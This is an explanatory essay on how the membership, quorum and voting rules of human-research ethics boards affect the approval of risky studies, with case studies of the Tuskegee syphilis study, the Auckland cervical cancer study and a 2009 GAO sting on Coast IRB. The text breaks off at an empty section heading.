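# How the membership of ethics review boards, and dissent within them, affect the approval of risky research

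## Who sits on an ethics review board, and how many must agree?

An ethics review board is a committee that must approve research before it starts. Its members read plans for studies that could harm participants, and decide whether the risks are acceptable and whether participants will understand what they are agreeing to. In the United States, a board that reviews research on human subjects is called an institutional review board, or IRB. The current American rules grew out of research scandals, and they leave much to the members' judgment. An IRB may have as few as five members, three of them can hold a valid meeting, and two of those three can approve a study.

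Most of the rules are in the Common Rule, the federal policy on human-subjects research. It applies to research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), testimony to Congress from the Government Accountability Office, reported that 17 agencies besides the Department of Health and Human Services followed some form of it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own, nearly identical rules on membership and voting for trials of the products it regulates, whoever pays for them. A privately funded study that involves no such product can fall outside both sets of rules.

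IRBs traditionally belonged to universities and hospitals, so many of them judge the work of their own colleagues. Kutz defined an independent IRB as a private board that is not part of the organisation whose research it reviews. The sponsor of the research usually pays it. In internal review, people whom an organisation employs or appoints decide whether that organisation may run its own experiment.

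### From protocol to decision

A researcher sends the board a protocol, which is the written plan of the study, and the consent forms that participants would sign. For a drug trial, the board also needs the results of earlier tests on animals and people. The file can get large, and on many boards most members do not read all of it. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) accepts a "primary reviewer" system, in which one or more members study the complete file and the others receive at least the consent documents and a reasonably detailed summary of the protocol. All members must have access to the complete file before and during the meeting. The primary reviewer presents the study, and the members discuss it and vote. Fifteen people may therefore vote on a protocol that only one or two of them have read in full, with the rest relying heavily on those reviewers'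 description.

Under the Common Rule, a board can approve a study only if it finds that the design minimizes risks and that the remaining risks are "reasonable" in relation to the expected benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge expected from the study (eCFR, *Protection of Human Subjects*, 2017, text as of 4 June 2026). It must also find that the researchers will choose participants fairly, obtain informed consent and, where appropriate, monitor safety and protect privacy. The rule sets no numerical threshold for "reasonable", so two conscientious members can disagree about the same protocol. However, a board should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the findings, such as effects on public policy, among the risks of the research.

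The board can approve a study, require changes before approving it, or refuse it. Many boards also defer a decision while they wait for more information. If the board refuses a study, it must give the researcher written reasons and a chance to respond. After approving a study, the board can still suspend it for breaking the conditions of approval or causing unexpected serious harm, and it must review most higher-risk studies again at least once a year.

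The chair or another experienced member can review a study without a meeting if it poses no more than "minimal risk" and falls into a category on a government list. Minimal risk means risk no greater than that of daily life or a routine medical examination. Minor changes to studies the board has already approved can be reviewed the same way. The reviewer can approve the research or ask for changes alone, but only a full meeting can refuse it.

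### The seats

Section 46.107 of the Common Rule requires at least five members "with varying backgrounds". Together they must have the expertise to judge the research the institution usually does. The rule also mentions diversity of race, gender and culture, and sensitivity to community attitudes. A board that regularly reviews research on children, prisoners or other people vulnerable to pressure must consider including someone who knows that group.

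Beyond this general language, the rule fixes three kinds of seat:

- at least one member whose primary concerns are scientific;
- at least one member whose primary concerns are nonscientific, usually called the nonscientist;
- at least one unaffiliated member, who has no tie to the institution and no immediate family member with one.

The FDA confirms that a nonscientist from outside the institution can fill both the nonscientist and unaffiliated seats, though it urges boards to aim for more variety than that. The smallest possible board could therefore have four of the institution's own scientists and one outside nonscientist. That board would fill every required seat, but it would fit poorly with the requirement for varying backgrounds. A board can also have no member who is both a layperson and an outsider, for example if a hospital's own lawyer is the nonscientist and a physician from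 another hospital is the unaffiliated member.

Regulators differ on who counts as a nonscientist. The FDA's interpretation is close to the everyday meaning of "lay member", someone who is neither a scientist nor a health professional. It excludes nurses and pharmacists, and gives lawyers, clergy and ethicists as past examples of people who qualify. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees the Common Rule for the health department, has instead considered whether a person's training, background and occupation would incline them to see research from outside any biomedical or behavioural discipline. A geologist might count as a nonscientist under OHRP's wording.

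The health secretary's advisory committee on research protections, SACHRP, objected to this wording in January 2011. Its *Recommendation on IRB Membership and Definition of Non-scientist* proposed that geologists and statisticians count as scientists, that a schoolteacher with old training in psychology could count as a nonscientist, and that the two agencies publish one joint definition. The FDA's answer of February 2025 repeats the wording that SACHRP had criticised. SACHRP also said that the purpose of the nonscientist's seat is to give the board at least one person who does not identify with the researchers whose work it reviews.

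The rules come closest to requiring scepticism by specifying members' occupations and ties. They reserve no seat for a sceptic, meaning someone inclined to doubt that a study's benefits justify its risks. A chaplain may be the most trusting member of a board and a cardiologist the least. The regulation is based on the assumption that members' backgrounds help, but whether background is a good proxy for independence of mind is an empirical question.

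Each institution must keep a list of its board's members showing their degrees, their roles and any employment or other relationship with the institution. Boards have also had to send their roster to the government when they register. In May 2025, Virginia Commonwealth University's research office reported that OHRP and the FDA had proposed dropping the roster from the registration form (VCU, 2025). The duty to keep a list does not depend on that form.

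### The count

A quorum is the number and kind of members who must be present for a vote to count. Section 46.108 sets it at a majority of the board's members, including at least one nonscientist. The board can then approve a study if a majority of the members present vote for it. If only six members of a ten-member board attend, four votes are enough.

A board with $N$ members on its roster has a quorum of $q = \lfloor N/2 \rfloor + 1$, where the brackets mean "round down". If exactly $q$ members attend, approval takes $\lfloor q/2 \rfloor + 1$ votes.

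| Members on the roster | Quorum | Votes to approve at bare quorum | Share of the whole board | Votes withheld that would block approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 40% | 2 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 40% | 3 |
| 15 | 8 | 5 | 33% | 4 |
| 25 | 13 | 7 | 28% | 7 |

The quorum figures for boards of ten and fifteen match the worked examples in guidance on meeting minutes that the health department (HHS) and the FDA published in September 2017. As boards grow, the smallest share of members that can approve a study falls towards a quarter.

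The number of votes a study needs therefore depends on how many members attend. On a board of fifteen, it needs eight votes if everyone attends but only five if eight members do. Suppose that five of the fifteen favour a risky protocol and ten oppose it. The protocol fails by ten votes to five if everyone attends, but passes by five to three if seven of the opponents are absent. This example is extreme, but it is lawful as long as one of the eight members present is a nonscientist.

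Members who are not in the room may take part by telephone or video if they have received the documents in advance, and they then count toward the quorum and vote like everyone else. An absent member may email an opinion, which the others may consider, but HHS does not allow the board to count it as a vote. An absent member also may not send a colleague to vote instead, unless the institution has formally appointed that colleague as an alternate in advance.

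### What a recusal does

Recusal is a member's withdrawal from a decision because of a conflict of interest, and the clearest case is a researcher whose own study is up for review. The Common Rule bars that member from taking part in the review, except to give information the board requests. The FDA lets each board decide whether the member must leave the room.

A recused member, though, counts as absent for the quorum. The board's total membership doesn't change, so the quorum stays the same while the number present drops by one. On a board of five with three members present, one recusal leaves two, and the board can no longer vote on that study. With four present, one recusal leaves three, and two of them can still approve the study. A board of fifteen with eight present also loses its quorum at the first recusal. If the recused member is the only nonscientist present, the board loses its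 quorum no matter how many scientists remain.

A board that loses its quorum has to bring in an alternate or wait. *IRB Policy 3.2 Quorum* (2025), from the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, is typical. It forbids any further action or vote until the quorum is restored.

Recusal and abstention affect a vote differently. A member who abstains still counts toward the total when the majority is calculated, so an abstention works much like a vote against, while a recused member is left out of the total. Suppose ten members of a fifteen-member board are present, with five in favour of a study and four opposed. If the tenth member abstains, the study fails because five votes out of ten is not a majority. If the tenth has a conflict of interest and withdraws, the study passes with five votes out of nine. HHS accordingly tells boards not to record a recusal as an abstention.

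### Who may be missing

The rule names three kinds of member: a scientist, a nonscientist and an unaffiliated member. Of these, section 46.108 requires only the nonscientist to attend, although a board without a scientist could hardly judge most protocols competently.

The unaffiliated member's absence matters more in practice. If a board's nonscientist is the hospital's own lawyer and its only unaffiliated member is away, the board can still meet and approve a colleague's study with nobody present from outside the institution. The FDA acknowledges that the quorum rule permits such meetings but considers it unacceptable for all the unaffiliated members to be absent frequently, without defining "frequently". It also notes that many boards have appointed more than one unaffiliated member.

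The federal rule sets a minimum quorum, and institutions may set a stricter one. Rutgers' meeting checklist, *Quorum and Expertise* (2025), includes checkboxes for a scientist, an unaffiliated member and someone who represents the general perspective of research subjects, in addition to the majority and the nonscientist. UAMS takes a protocol off the agenda if no reviewer with the right background for that type of participant is present. The University of California, San Diego is closer to the federal minimum. Its staff training, *Quorum* (2025), describes the unaffiliated member as "generally present" and notes that federal regulations require only that the roster include such a member.

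### After the vote

Under Section 46.112, officials of the institution may stop a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has not. The rule leans towards caution. For example, a dean who wants a lucrative trial to go ahead cannot overrule the board, at least formally.

FDA rules do not prohibit a researcher from taking a refused study to a second board, though the FDA expects that board to receive the first one's written reasons. An institution with its own IRB can generally prevent this, because an outside board needs the institution's written agreement to review a study there. A single vote matters more when a study has several American sites, because the Common Rule now generally requires all of them to rely on one IRB's approval.

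Section 46.115 requires the minutes of a meeting to show who attended, what the board did, how many members voted for, voted against or abstained, the basis for any refusal or required change, and a written summary of "controverted issues and their resolution". The minutes should therefore record dissent, whether it is an objection raised in the meeting or a vote against the majority. HHS lists recording only "Passed unanimously" among its examples of noncompliance because it omits the number of votes.

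The minutes need not record how each member voted or what each person argued, and FDA rules give neither the public nor the sponsor a right to read them. Section 46.115 requires the minutes to include reasons when a board refuses a study or asks for changes, but not when it approves one. If nobody objects, the minutes of an approval can contain little more than an attendance list and a vote count.

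## Why did medical committees let harmful studies go on when colleagues objected?

In two research scandals, committees made up mostly of doctors let a study continue even though colleagues objected. In February 1969, five advisers to the United States Public Health Service considered whether to end its study of untreated syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama. One urged treatment, but the study went on for three more years. In 1966, the medical committee of National Women's Hospital in Auckland, New Zealand, approved a study in which a gynaecologist left some women's abnormal cervical cells in place to see whether they would turn into cancer. Two of the hospital's specialists raised concerns about it for more than a decade.

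Each committee had to decide whether a risky study should go ahead, though neither was an ethics review board in today's sense. Official inquiries later collected the paperwork, which documents the objections in some detail.

### The Tuskegee panel

The Public Health Service began its study in 1932 to see how syphilis develops without treatment. It followed about 430 black men with the disease and about 200 without it (Susan Reverby, *An Opportunity of This Kind*, 2022). The doctors told the men with syphilis only that they had "bad blood". They did not offer penicillin even after it became generally available in the early 1950s.

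The Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel, in its *Report on Charge I* (1973), found no written protocol and no evidence that the men had given informed consent. It also found letters from 1941 and 1942 showing that the local draft board had agreed to a request to leave 256 study participants off its list of draftees needing treatment.

The 1969 meeting took place because of Peter Buxtun, who traced people with syphilis in San Francisco for the Public Health Service and persuaded them to get tested. He overheard a colleague talking about a doctor who had upset officials by giving penicillin to one of the Tuskegee men. According to *Tuskegee Truth Teller*, a profile in The American Scholar based on interviews with him, Buxtun sent for the study's reports and then went to the library to read about the Nuremberg trials of Nazi doctors. In November 1966 he wrote to William Brown, head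 of the service's venereal disease section, to ask whether anyone had told the men what the study was.

Brown drafted a reply but apparently never sent it. In March 1967 he summoned Buxtun to Atlanta, where John Cutler, a senior official who had worked on the study, berated him and insisted that the men were volunteers. Buxtun answered by reading aloud from one of Cutler's reports, which stated that the men would not have taken part without the promise of burial expenses. He heard nothing more from Brown. In November 1968 Buxtun wrote again, this time stressing that every man in the study was black, which he called "political dynamite".

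Brown did not answer that letter either. Instead, as Reverby tells it, Buxtun's complaints led David Sencer, the director of the National Communicable Disease Center (now the CDC), to call a meeting of outside advisers for 6 February 1969. By then Buxtun had left the service, and he is not on the attendance list. The official list gives five committee members:

- Gene Stollerman, chairman of the department of medicine at the University of Tennessee, Memphis;
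- Johannes Ipsen Jr., professor of community medicine at the University of Pennsylvania;
- Ira Myers, Alabama's State Health Officer;
- J. Lawton Smith, associate professor of ophthalmology at the University of Miami;
- Clyde Kiser (the list misspells him "Kaiser"), a senior member of the technical staff at the Milbank Memorial Fund, a New York foundation.

The twelve other people who attended outnumbered the advisers by more than two to one. Eleven of them, including Sencer, his assistant director Bruce Dull, and Brown, worked for the center, whose study the advisers were reviewing. The twelfth, Sidney Olansky of Emory University, had run the study in the 1950s.

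Several of the advisers had ties to the study. Kiser's foundation had paid for the men's autopsies since the 1930s, Smith had published research using the study's data in 1967, and Myers was the top health official of a state whose board of health had cooperated in the study. If three members of a five-member IRB had these ties today and the board treated them as conflicts of interest, their recusals would leave two members, too few for a quorum. After survivors and families sued the foundation, Kiser described his role as that of "an observer".

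### What the panel heard and concluded

The meeting to decide whether the study should stop or continue lasted three hours and ten minutes. According to the summary that the 1973 panel reprinted, the participants considered how the study had begun, whether the men were still available, and how the survivors were doing. They then listed what they could still learn, such as how blood test results related to illness from syphilis.

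The participants cited the danger of a Herxheimer reaction as a reason not to treat the men. This reaction can happen when a drug kills the bacteria that cause syphilis and the dying bacteria release toxins. The participants feared that it could make men who already had heart or neurological disease sicker, or even kill them.

The summary ends with four points:

- nobody would ever repeat this type of study;
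- there were still medical facts to learn by continuing it;
- the men should not get treatment unless they had signs of active syphilis;
- the Public Health Service should have more contact with the county health department and medical society, so that they would cooperate.

The summary contains no vote, and a reader would assume that everyone agreed. Jay Katz, a physician at Yale Law School and a member of the 1973 panel, thought his colleagues had left too much out. In *Reservations about the Panel Report on Charge I*, he reported that a longer transcript showed one of the five advisers repeatedly emphasising a moral obligation to treat the "patients". The rest of the committee did not take up the adviser's plea. Katz thought the committee was worried partly about bad publicity, and he quoted a remark from the transcript that good relations with the local medical society would mean "there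 would be no need to answer criticism".

Katz did not name the adviser who objected, but the adviser was almost certainly Stollerman. Reverby writes that only Stollerman objected, and Katz's dissenter was one of the same five men. Reverby also quotes an official's note of Stollerman's views, which has a different emphasis from the transcript that Katz read. In the note, Stollerman calls the study a "hot potato" because of race and public relations, wonders whether the men in the study could sue over the lack of treatment, and wants the problem worked out as soon as possible. He may well have made a moral argument as well, but the passage Reverby quotes is about risk to the agency, and the moral argument appears in neither that passage nor the summary.

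Others besides Stollerman raised the subject. Sencer repeatedly asked whether treatment was now appropriate, because he worried about how the study would look without it. Kiser told him that "the public conscience would not accept" such a study if someone proposed it now. In his memo to the foundation, Kiser also recorded someone saying that the state required informed consent, but that the men had too little education for anyone to explain it to them.

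The panel heard most of the relevant objections in some form. The specialists seem to have settled the matter by treating it as a question about the dangers of penicillin, on which they were the experts. Katz thought the dispute over penicillin was irrelevant, because the investigators had never told the men that treatment existed or let them choose.

The advisers also depended on the center's staff for their facts. Brown told them that autopsies had shown syphilis to be the primary cause of death in only seven men. Reverby counted fifteen by 1969, using death certificates in the men's medical records.

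### After the meeting

The panel only gave advice, and Sencer made the decision. He sent two staff members to speak to the county health officer and to the Macon County Medical Society, whose members were by then almost all black. There is little reliable evidence of what the local doctors said.

Luther McRae, the society's president in 1969, claimed decades later that his colleague Henry Foster had looked dismayed at a meeting about the study that May but had not objected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doctor Says Foster Attended Earlier Talk on Syphilis Test*. Foster, whom the White House had just nominated as Surgeon General when McRae made the claim, denied knowing of the study before 1972. Both sides agreed that the minutes had been lost or destroyed.

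Sencer believed he had local support, and he kept the study going. According to Reverby, one of his reasons was that he could not see how to pay the families the promised burial money if the study ended.

Objections continued inside the agency. In 1970 two of its doctors, Anne Yobs and Arnold Schroeter, separately recommended closing the study. A third, James Lucas, wrote that nothing learned from it would "prevent, find, or cure a single case of infectious syphilis". The 1973 panel quoted this remark alongside the recommendations to close, but Reverby found that Lucas went on to recommend continuing the study, with regular examinations and blood tests.

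Buxtun eventually gave his documents to Edith Lederer, a friend at the Associated Press. The AP published the story in July 1972, and the scandal that followed ended the study.

The 1973 panel said the 1969 meeting, at three hours and ten minutes, was too short to study the issues in depth. It also said that medicine was "eminently represented" but that lawyers and other scholars from outside medicine were not adequately represented "for so sensitive a study". The historian James H. Jones, whom Reverby quotes, adds that nobody at the meeting had training in medical ethics, nobody was black, and nobody mentioned the Public Health Service's own 1966 guidelines on human experiments. The service was asking institutions that received its grants to follow those guidelines but, as Katz pointed out, did not review the Tuskegee study when it issued them.

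### Auckland: who approved Green's study?

Carcinoma in situ, or CIS, is a patch of abnormal cells confined to the surface layer of the cervix. If the cells grow into deeper tissue, the woman has invasive cancer, which can kill her. By the early 1960s most specialists believed that CIS often led to invasive cancer. They usually removed the abnormal tissue by hysterectomy or cone biopsy, in which a surgeon cuts out a cone-shaped piece of the cervix.

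Herbert Green, an associate professor at National Women's Hospital, believed that carcinoma in situ (CIS) did not develop into invasive cancer. In 1966 he proposed taking only small tissue samples from women with CIS, to check that they did not already have invasive cancer, and then monitoring them.

Most of what follows about the study comes from the findings of Silvia Cartwright, the judge who ran the government inquiry of 1987 and 1988. Sandra Coney's *Timeline of the Enquiry* summarises those findings, with page references to the judge's report. Coney was a party to the dispute, since she co-wrote the magazine article that led to the inquiry, but her summary is mostly quotations.

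The hospital's medical committee approved Green's proposal in 1966. Its chairman was Green's senior academic colleague Denis Bonham, the professor who headed the hospital's academic department, as The Press' *Witness tells of learning about hospital problems* (1987) reported from the inquiry.

It is unclear whether the vote was unanimous, because Coney's summary gives no count. Joseph Jordan, a British professor of gynaecology who testified at the inquiry, spoke as if nobody had objected. In The Press' *Cancer trial approval decried* (1987), he assumed that the committee's members knew less than Green about world opinion, since otherwise "there would have been some objections". But Cartwright wrote that the first oral and written challenge to the proposal came 21 years before the 1987 magazine article, which would be 1966. In the summary, Coney does not identify the challenger or say whether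 the challenge came before the approval.

There is better evidence on why the committee approved the study. Jordan thought Green's "strength of character" probably had some bearing on the approval. According to *Data still have potential*, a newspaper report of his testimony, Bonham conceded that he would have been more concerned in 1966 if he had known the international literature better, but maintained that the committee had been reasonably informed. Both accounts suggest that the other members relied on Green to tell them what the evidence was. The committee accepted some safeguards for the patients, but Cartwright called them "illusory" and found that Green ignored them.

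### McIndoe and McLean object

The two main objectors were well placed to see what was happening to the patients. William McIndoe examined the women's cervixes through a magnifying instrument called a colposcope, and Malcolm McLean was the pathologist who studied their tissue. McIndoe was raising concerns by 1969. By the end of that year, three patients had developed invasive cancer, and Cartwright concluded that Green should have recognised at that point that his study was unsafe.

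Green told the inquiry that he could not remember McIndoe's early memos. Cartwright suggested that either a more forceful man had brushed McIndoe aside or Green had ignored any view contrary to his own.

McIndoe and McLean then put their case more formally, McIndoe in a memorandum of December 1973 and McLean in one of May 1974. Both memoranda are among the appendices to Cartwright's report, which are listed in the Women's Health Council's *The Cartwright Report Files*. The two men and the hospital's medical superintendent, Dr Warren, also complained to the superintendent-in-chief of the Auckland Hospital Board, which ran the hospital. He did not consider the matter urgent, and Cartwright thought he should have kept direct control of it.

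In 1975 a working party inside the hospital looked into the complaints and reported to the medical committee, the same body that had approved the study. The working party wrote its own narrow terms of reference. In Cartwright's view, it avoided the central issue of whether the study put women at risk of invasive cancer or a late diagnosis. She accused its members of "confusing etiquette with ethics" because they tried to repair relations among the staff. At the inquiry, counsel challenged Bonham to explain why the working party had dropped more than half of the cases presented to it, according to the newspaper report *Cancer probe told cases ignored*.

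The working party was probably the best chance to stop the harm. It had specific cases, named objectors and years of follow-up, all of which the committee had lacked in 1966. Cartwright believed that her inquiry would have been unnecessary if the working party had dealt with the real issue.

### The hospital's ethics committee

By the time of the inquiry the hospital also had an ethics committee. Cartwright read ten years of its minutes and found that Bonham had chaired every meeting. He never stepped aside, although most of the proposals came from his department and some were his own. The committee had no formal guidelines and rarely saw consent forms. It did not review research already under way, which included Green's study, so it never had to approve the study or renew its approval.

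The committee had one lay member, a retired pharmacist who was also a deputy coroner. Under the FDA's present guidance, a board could not count a pharmacist as a nonscientist. Cartwright judged lay representation on the committee inadequate. This lay member apparently never got to vote on the study, so the case doesn't show that lay members make no difference.

In 1984 McIndoe and McLean published their evidence with the gynaecologist Ron Jones and the statistician Peter Mullins. They reviewed the cases of 948 patients, according to *The '1984 McIndoe' Paper*, a page on the website Cartwright Inquiry. Women whose smears stayed abnormal were about 25 times as likely to develop invasive cancer as women whose smears had returned to normal. Bonham had opposed McIndoe's work on the paper. After it was published, neither the medical committee nor the ethics committee noticeably reacted, and the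 dean of the medical school did not read it.

Phillida Bunkle, a women's health campaigner, wrote to the ethics committee about the study, and Cartwright later criticised Bonham's reply. In June 1987 Bunkle and Coney published their article in the Auckland magazine *Metro*. The government set up the inquiry within ten days, according to the Women's Health Council's *The Cartwright Inquiry*.

In August 1988, Cartwright reported that a minority of the women had received inadequate treatment by the standards of the time, and that some of them had developed invasive cancer or died as a result. Only one of the women she interviewed had known she was in a study. The number of deaths is less certain. *Cervical cancer patients sacrificed, inquiry told* reports that counsel for the *Metro* writers put it at 26 or more in his closing submission, but this was one side's claim. Cartwright also gave the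 health minister the names of 140 women whom doctors needed to contact again, and noted that she still had no evidence that anyone had formally ended the study.

### The dispute over Cartwright's findings

Green never answered the charges before a disciplinary body because the Medical Council decided in 1990 that he was not fit enough to defend himself. Some doctors and writers have argued ever since that the inquiry wronged him. *Metro* itself published an article in July 1990 that called the inquiry a witch-hunt. A month later a court struck out an attempt to have the findings reviewed. One of the two people behind it, a former neighbour of Green's, agreed that her grounds had no substance.

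The historian Linda Bryder gave the fullest defence in *A History of the 'Unfortunate Experiment' at National Women's Hospital* (2009). She had expected to rely on Coney's book for her chapter about the inquiry, but after reading the medical journals of the period, she concluded that the inquiry had misunderstood Green. In her account, there was a real international debate about how often CIS became cancer, and Green was a cautious doctor who wanted to spare women unnecessary surgery. NZHistory's *Cartwright Report condemns treatment of cervical cancer patients* summarises the critics' position as being that the hospital's regime was unexceptional for its time.

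Raffle and Gray (2020), in *The 1960s cervical screening incident at National Women's Hospital, Auckland, New Zealand*, made a narrower case, focusing on a "special series" of 33 women whom Green managed between 1965 and 1970 with only a small biopsy. They linked the study to a real concern that doctors were overtreating lesions that caused no symptoms, and they described the follow-up as careful. But they said the women got no further treatment unless they showed signs of progressing to invasive cancer. Their description of the design is close to Cartwright's, though they are more sympathetic to Green's reasons.

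Jordan knew of no other hospital that had left women with CIS untreated since 1966. According to the newspaper report *Dr Green 'believed in his theories'*, Lowell Goddard, the lawyer assisting the inquiry, said that other researchers had done similar studies, which had shown that the condition could become invasive. Her point makes Green's position in 1966 seem a little more reasonable, because he was not the only doctor to have studied the question, but also a little less so, because there was already evidence against his answer.

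The sharpest disagreement is about the cancer figures. Jones, the gynaecologist on the 1984 paper, argued that Green had distorted his results by removing cases of invasive cancer from his series. According to the Cartwright Inquiry website's page *University of Auckland*, Bryder replied that the hospital's overall rate of invasion was not high compared with other countries. Even if the rate is right, the reply is weak, because most of the hospital's patients received treatment and the overall rate could look normal while a small untreated group did very badly.

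The 25-fold difference doesn't directly measure the harm from withholding treatment, because women whose smears stayed abnormal may have had worse disease to begin with.

Charlotte Paul, one of Cartwright's medical advisers, published a detailed critique of Bryder's book in 2010. *Controversy 2012*, on the same website, records that Bunkle and Joanna Manning, a law academic, replied in 2012 to a review of the book in a Royal Society journal.

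On the evidence from both sides, Cartwright's main findings about the harm seem largely sound, though Green's motives look better than the early publicity suggested. This dispute matters less for judging the committees. Even if Green's doubts were reasonable in 1966, someone had to check them against the patients' results once his colleagues reported cancers, and the 1975 working party did not.

### What the objectors lacked

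Stollerman had no firm ally on the panel, but a second dissenter might not have changed the outcome. In Auckland, McIndoe had the support of McLean from early on, then of the medical superintendent, and eventually of Jones and Mullins, and they still could not get the study stopped from inside.

The colleagues who objected lacked an ally with power over Green and Bonham. Jones told the NZ Herald that the hospital had an academic elite, and that the friction between Green and McIndoe was like "David and Goliath". Jones was the most junior specialist on his clinical team when he co-wrote the 1984 paper. He believed he could set aside the hospital's loyalties partly because he had trained elsewhere.

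Recording an objection was not enough to stop a study either. The summary of Stollerman's meeting left out his argument, which came to light only when Katz read the transcript four years later. The hospital's committees disregarded McIndoe and McLean's memos and, finally, their paper in a respected journal. But documents became very important once outsiders had them. Buxtun's file persuaded Lederer after his spoken account had failed to interest other reporters, and the 1984 paper prompted Coney and Bunkle to start investigating.

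The clearest similarity between the two cases is that formal complaints went to people responsible for the studies. Buxtun wrote to the head of the section that ran the study he objected to, and the Auckland working party reported to the committee that had approved the study there. The objections had little effect until journalists published them, almost six years after Buxtun's first letter and about eighteen years after McIndoe's first known warnings.

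These are only two cases, and they are known because they went so badly. If a committee listens to an objector and stops a study early, there is usually no scandal or inquiry. The cases therefore show how dissent can fail, but not how often it does.

### Would different members have decided differently?

At Tuskegee, adding people from outside medicine might not have been enough to stop the study. Kiser was a sociologist, yet his memo to the foundation focused on the study's scientific flaws, ignored the moral ones, and advised the foundation to keep paying.

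A black member would not necessarily have objected either. Reverby cites Paul Cornely, the first black president of the American Public Health Association, who had taught the study to medical students at Howard University. Neither he nor his students protested, and he later felt guilty about it. The Macon County doctors did not stop the study in 1969 either, whatever they said in private. Reverby concludes that more diverse members might raise questions that others overlook, but that their presence guarantees nothing.

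A panel without ties to the study would have been more likely to recommend treatment. In a majority vote, Stollerman would have needed two of the other four advisers to side with him, and three of those four had some connection to the study. A lawyer might also have turned his question about lawsuits into a warning that Sencer could not easily ignore. If independent members had replaced the three connected advisers, and they had included a lawyer and someone who could speak for the men, it seems more likely than not that the panel would have recommended treatment. Sencer could still have rejected that advice, whereas an IRB's refusal would have bound him.

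The most useful addition to the Auckland committee in 1966 would probably have been an independent gynaecologist. A gynaecologist such as Jordan, who testified that he would never have allowed the study, could have challenged Green's account of the medical literature, on which the committee's doctors relied. A lay member could not easily have done that, but could have asked what Green would tell the women. That question alone might have exposed the problem, since Cartwright believed that fewer women would have developed cancer if they had known about the study.

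Even a better committee might have approved a more careful version of the proposal in 1966, when none of the women in the study had yet developed cancer. The evidence against the study grew afterwards, so the women also needed independent people with the authority to review it again and stop it.

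## What does a unanimous approval show?

At Tuskegee and in Auckland, the committees carried on after some colleagues objected. A unanimous vote by a board of seven makes a study look safer, whether each member checked the protocol or one looked it over and the other six agreed.

In 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates government programmes for Congress, sent three independent IRBs a protocol for a surgical gel that did not exist. All seven members of Coast IRB, a for-profit board in Colorado Springs, voted to approve the study. According to a member of another board, its vote to reject the study was also unanimous.

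### The fake gel

Kutz, who led the investigation, described it to a House subcommittee in March 2009. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce published the hearing record, including the subcommittee's questions and the answers, as *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012).

The investigators invented a medical device company whose address was a mailbox, and a researcher with a forged CV and medical licence. They didn't know what a protocol looked like, so they found one on the FDA's website and replaced its contents, keeping the format. Their product, Adhesiabloc, was supposed to help women heal after surgery. It matched several of the FDA's published examples of "significant risk" devices, meaning devices that could seriously harm a participant.

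Anyone who read the protocol could have seen much of what was wrong with it, even without suspecting fraud. It called for putting a litre of the gel into the patient's abdomen but accounted for only 2.5% of the gel's contents. It mentioned tests on animals but gave no results. Bart Stupak, the subcommittee's chairman, pointed out that the surgeon had to leave the room while an assistant applied the gel. A patient who fell ill afterwards would go back to a doctor who knew nothing about it.

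GAO chose the three boards because they seemed to require less paperwork than others, and it told them by email that it was shopping for an IRB. Kutz did not name the boards in his written testimony, but the quotations Stupak read out at the hearing indicate which board was which.

| Board | Main requests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Coast | A consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand | Approved, 7–0 |
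| Fox | Results of the animal tests, including any harm to the animals; evidence of sterility and quality control | Staff never sent it to the board |
| Argus | Who made the gel; where the surgery would happen; who would choose the surgeons and take the biopsies; the diagram for recording incisions | Rejected, unanimously by one member's account |

An employee of Fox called the protocol "junk". The Argus member, who said he had 15 years' experience on the board, called it the riskiest thing he had seen there. GAO lacked the expertise to answer the boards' questions, so it withdrew the protocol from both.

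The comparison isn't perfectly fair to Coast. GAO falsely told Coast, and apparently only Coast, that the FDA had already cleared the gel for sale as equivalent to an existing device. Coast therefore had a reason to think the gel was safe that Fox and Argus did not have.

### What Coast did not check

Coast skipped a risk assessment because of the supposed clearance, and its minutes describe the gel as "probably very safe". A search of the FDA's online database would have found no such clearance. According to Stupak, a doctor who reviewed the study questioned the claim, but nobody followed up. The doctor then emailed the other members that a lack of FDA approval would not change his recommendation, which makes the false clearance a weaker excuse than it first appears.

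Coast also missed a problem with the researcher's medical licence. It was dated 1990, and Virginia requires doctors to renew their licences every two years.

Daniel Dueber, Coast's chief executive, told the subcommittee that his company was the victim of an illegal fraud. GAO had forged a state medical licence and invented an FDA clearance without any evidence that Coast had committed a crime. Medical Device Daily (2009) reported that Coast's lawyer also argued that the operation violated the separation of powers. Dueber said that no sponsor had ever deceived Coast in this way and that the regulations did not require it to verify such documents. By his account, defending the company had cost more than $100,000 and led to the loss of at least five jobs. Coast added in a press release, published in the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials, that no patient in a trial it reviewed had ever suffered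 serious physical harm.

Dueber also produced a toxicology report, dated the day before the hearing, which found no scientific basis for calling the gel's ingredients unsafe at the proposed dose. But GAO had never specified what made up the other 97.5% of the gel, so nobody could have known whether it was safe.

He had a reasonable point about the forgeries, since Fox and Argus didn't question the CV or the licence either. Felix Khin-Maung-Gyi, who ran another independent IRB, said in Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* that expecting a board to uncover such an elaborate scheme would be "a stretch of the imagination".

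Fox and Argus didn't need to uncover the fraud to object to what the protocol left out, and they would have had the same objections if the company had been real. Marjorie Speers, who headed an association that accredits research-protection programmes, noticed that the protocol had no plan for monitoring participants' safety. The fraud defence doesn't explain why seven people at Coast missed this omission.

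Joanne Less of the FDA offered a different reassurance, that a real sponsor would also have needed the FDA's permission to start a trial of such a risky device, so Coast's approval should not have been enough. This is correct, but the sponsor has to apply for that permission, and a sponsor willing to invent an FDA clearance might well have skipped the application.

In early March 2009, Coast said it had detected the fraud, according to CenterWatch's *IRB Uncovers Congressional 'Sting' Operation* (2009). Applied Clinical Trials' *Coast IRB Heeds Call of Congress and Pledges Comprehensive Reforms* (2009) reports that Coast promised twelve reforms four days after the hearing. In April, after the FDA found several violations, Coast announced that it would close.

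### How much do six more votes add?

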